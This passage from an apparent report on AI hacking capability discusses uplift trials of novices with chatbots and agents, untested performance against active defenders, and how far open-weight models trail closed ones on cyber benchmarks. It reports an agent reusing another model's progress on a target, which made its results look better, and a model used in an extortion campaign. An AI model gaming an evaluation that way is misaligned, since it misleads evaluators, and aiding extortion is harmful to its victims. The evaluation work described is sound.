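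The active-defenders target is essentially untested. Zero Energy had automatic protection but no security team, and no person or AI to respond to an incident. The simulated defender in some of AgentCyberRange's networks does much less than a skilled team would. The agents' noisiness suggests they would do worse against people who respond, but it doesn't show how much worse.

The answer will also depend on the defenders. *Water sector passes, government sector fails* (Starks, 2026) describes simulated attacks on two organisations by human testers from CISA, the US government's cyber defence agency. The testers gained initial access to both. The water facility quickly isolated them and stopped them going further, while the government organisation failed to act on its security alerts. If CISA had tested AI agents instead, they might have appeared competent against the government organisation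 and incompetent against the water facility.

### Novices and AI assistance

Whether an agent can hack on its own also affects who can carry out attacks. RAND, an American research organisation, studied this twice, first with people using chatbots and then with agents.

UK AISI commissioned the first, a randomised trial that ran from September 2025 to January 2026. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. Half of the 157 participants had access to leading models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and the other half had no AI. Everyone attempted three complete attack chains. On the easiest, AI access raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among people with technical skills. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI.

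Most of the differences were not statistically significant, which is weaker than showing that AI made no difference. Suppose half the participants were novices, so that about 39 of them had AI and 39 did not. The standard error of the difference in completion rates could then be as high as

√(0.5 × 0.5/39 + 0.5 × 0.5/39) ≈ 0.11

An 18-point gain is only about 1.6 times that, so a trial of this size could easily miss a large real effect. Refusals also slowed people down. Half of those with AI had at least one request refused, and 40% of that group needed three or more follow-ups.

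In the second study, from April 2026, Sperisen and colleagues gave the same challenges to Claude Code, which solved each in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. People had been given eight hours for the harder ones. The instructions contained no meaningful security knowledge, and a person intervened only when a program got stuck. In one case, an agent saved time and money by using progress that a different model had already made on the target, so some of the times and costs may be too low.

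The later study used better models and replaced the chatbot with an agent, so the results don't show how much each change contributed. A newer chatbot might have helped people more, and an agent built on an older model might have failed. The distinction hardly matters to an attacker, because someone who can install Claude Code no longer has to understand the model's suggestions, type them in correctly and interpret the results.

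Capture-the-flag challenges are easier than most real attacks, so the second study doesn't prove that any novice can break into a company. But low skill had already stopped being an absolute barrier to real attacks. In August 2025, Anthropic described a criminal with little expertise who used Claude in an extortion campaign against at least 17 organisations.

### When everyone has access

The companies behind the best hacking models can monitor their users, ban accounts and restrict the most dangerous features. These controls don't work on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run privately. When any attacker can get a given ability without such controls therefore depends on how far open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones.

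UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measures how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by finding an earlier closed model with similar scores and counting the months between the two releases. The lag was 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released from January to September 2025, and 4 to 7 months for two released in 2026. On 70 separate hacking tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, released four months earlier. On The Last Ones, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before it.

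UK AISI has more confidence in the shorter figure because it has many more separate tasks than networks. It made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, a lag of four to seven months means the open-weight model's horizon is about 36% to 55% as long as the best closed model's.

GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro also appeal to attackers because they cost less. At the developers' advertised prices, an attempt at The Last Ones using 100 million tokens costs about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far as the others, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the price of one attempt with Opus.

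UK AISI cautioned that its measured lag did not predict whether open-weight models would match the sudden gains of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Tests of Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026 by UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, provided early evidence. K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average and completed it once in ten attempts, as Woodward and Rogoyski report. Its average was close to the 16 steps of Opus 4.6, which was released in February, so the lag was about five months. K3's one completion came about three months after UK AISI reported Mythos Preview's first three completions.

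K3 lagged further behind in building exploits. On ExploitBench, a test with 41 flaws in Chrome's engine, it never ran code of its choosing, while the best closed models did so with about 20 of the flaws. This gap matters on hardened networks, because an attacker there is less likely to find a forgotten password or an unpatched machine.

GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026. If the lag of four to seven months holds, an open-weight model with similar hacking ability will appear between January and April 2027, or by July if the lag returns to ten months. It would take longer if open-weight models are weak at building exploits, or if more developers remove hacking skills before release. The NCSC found that some attackers also buy access from illegal resellers, so they aren't waiting for open-weight models.
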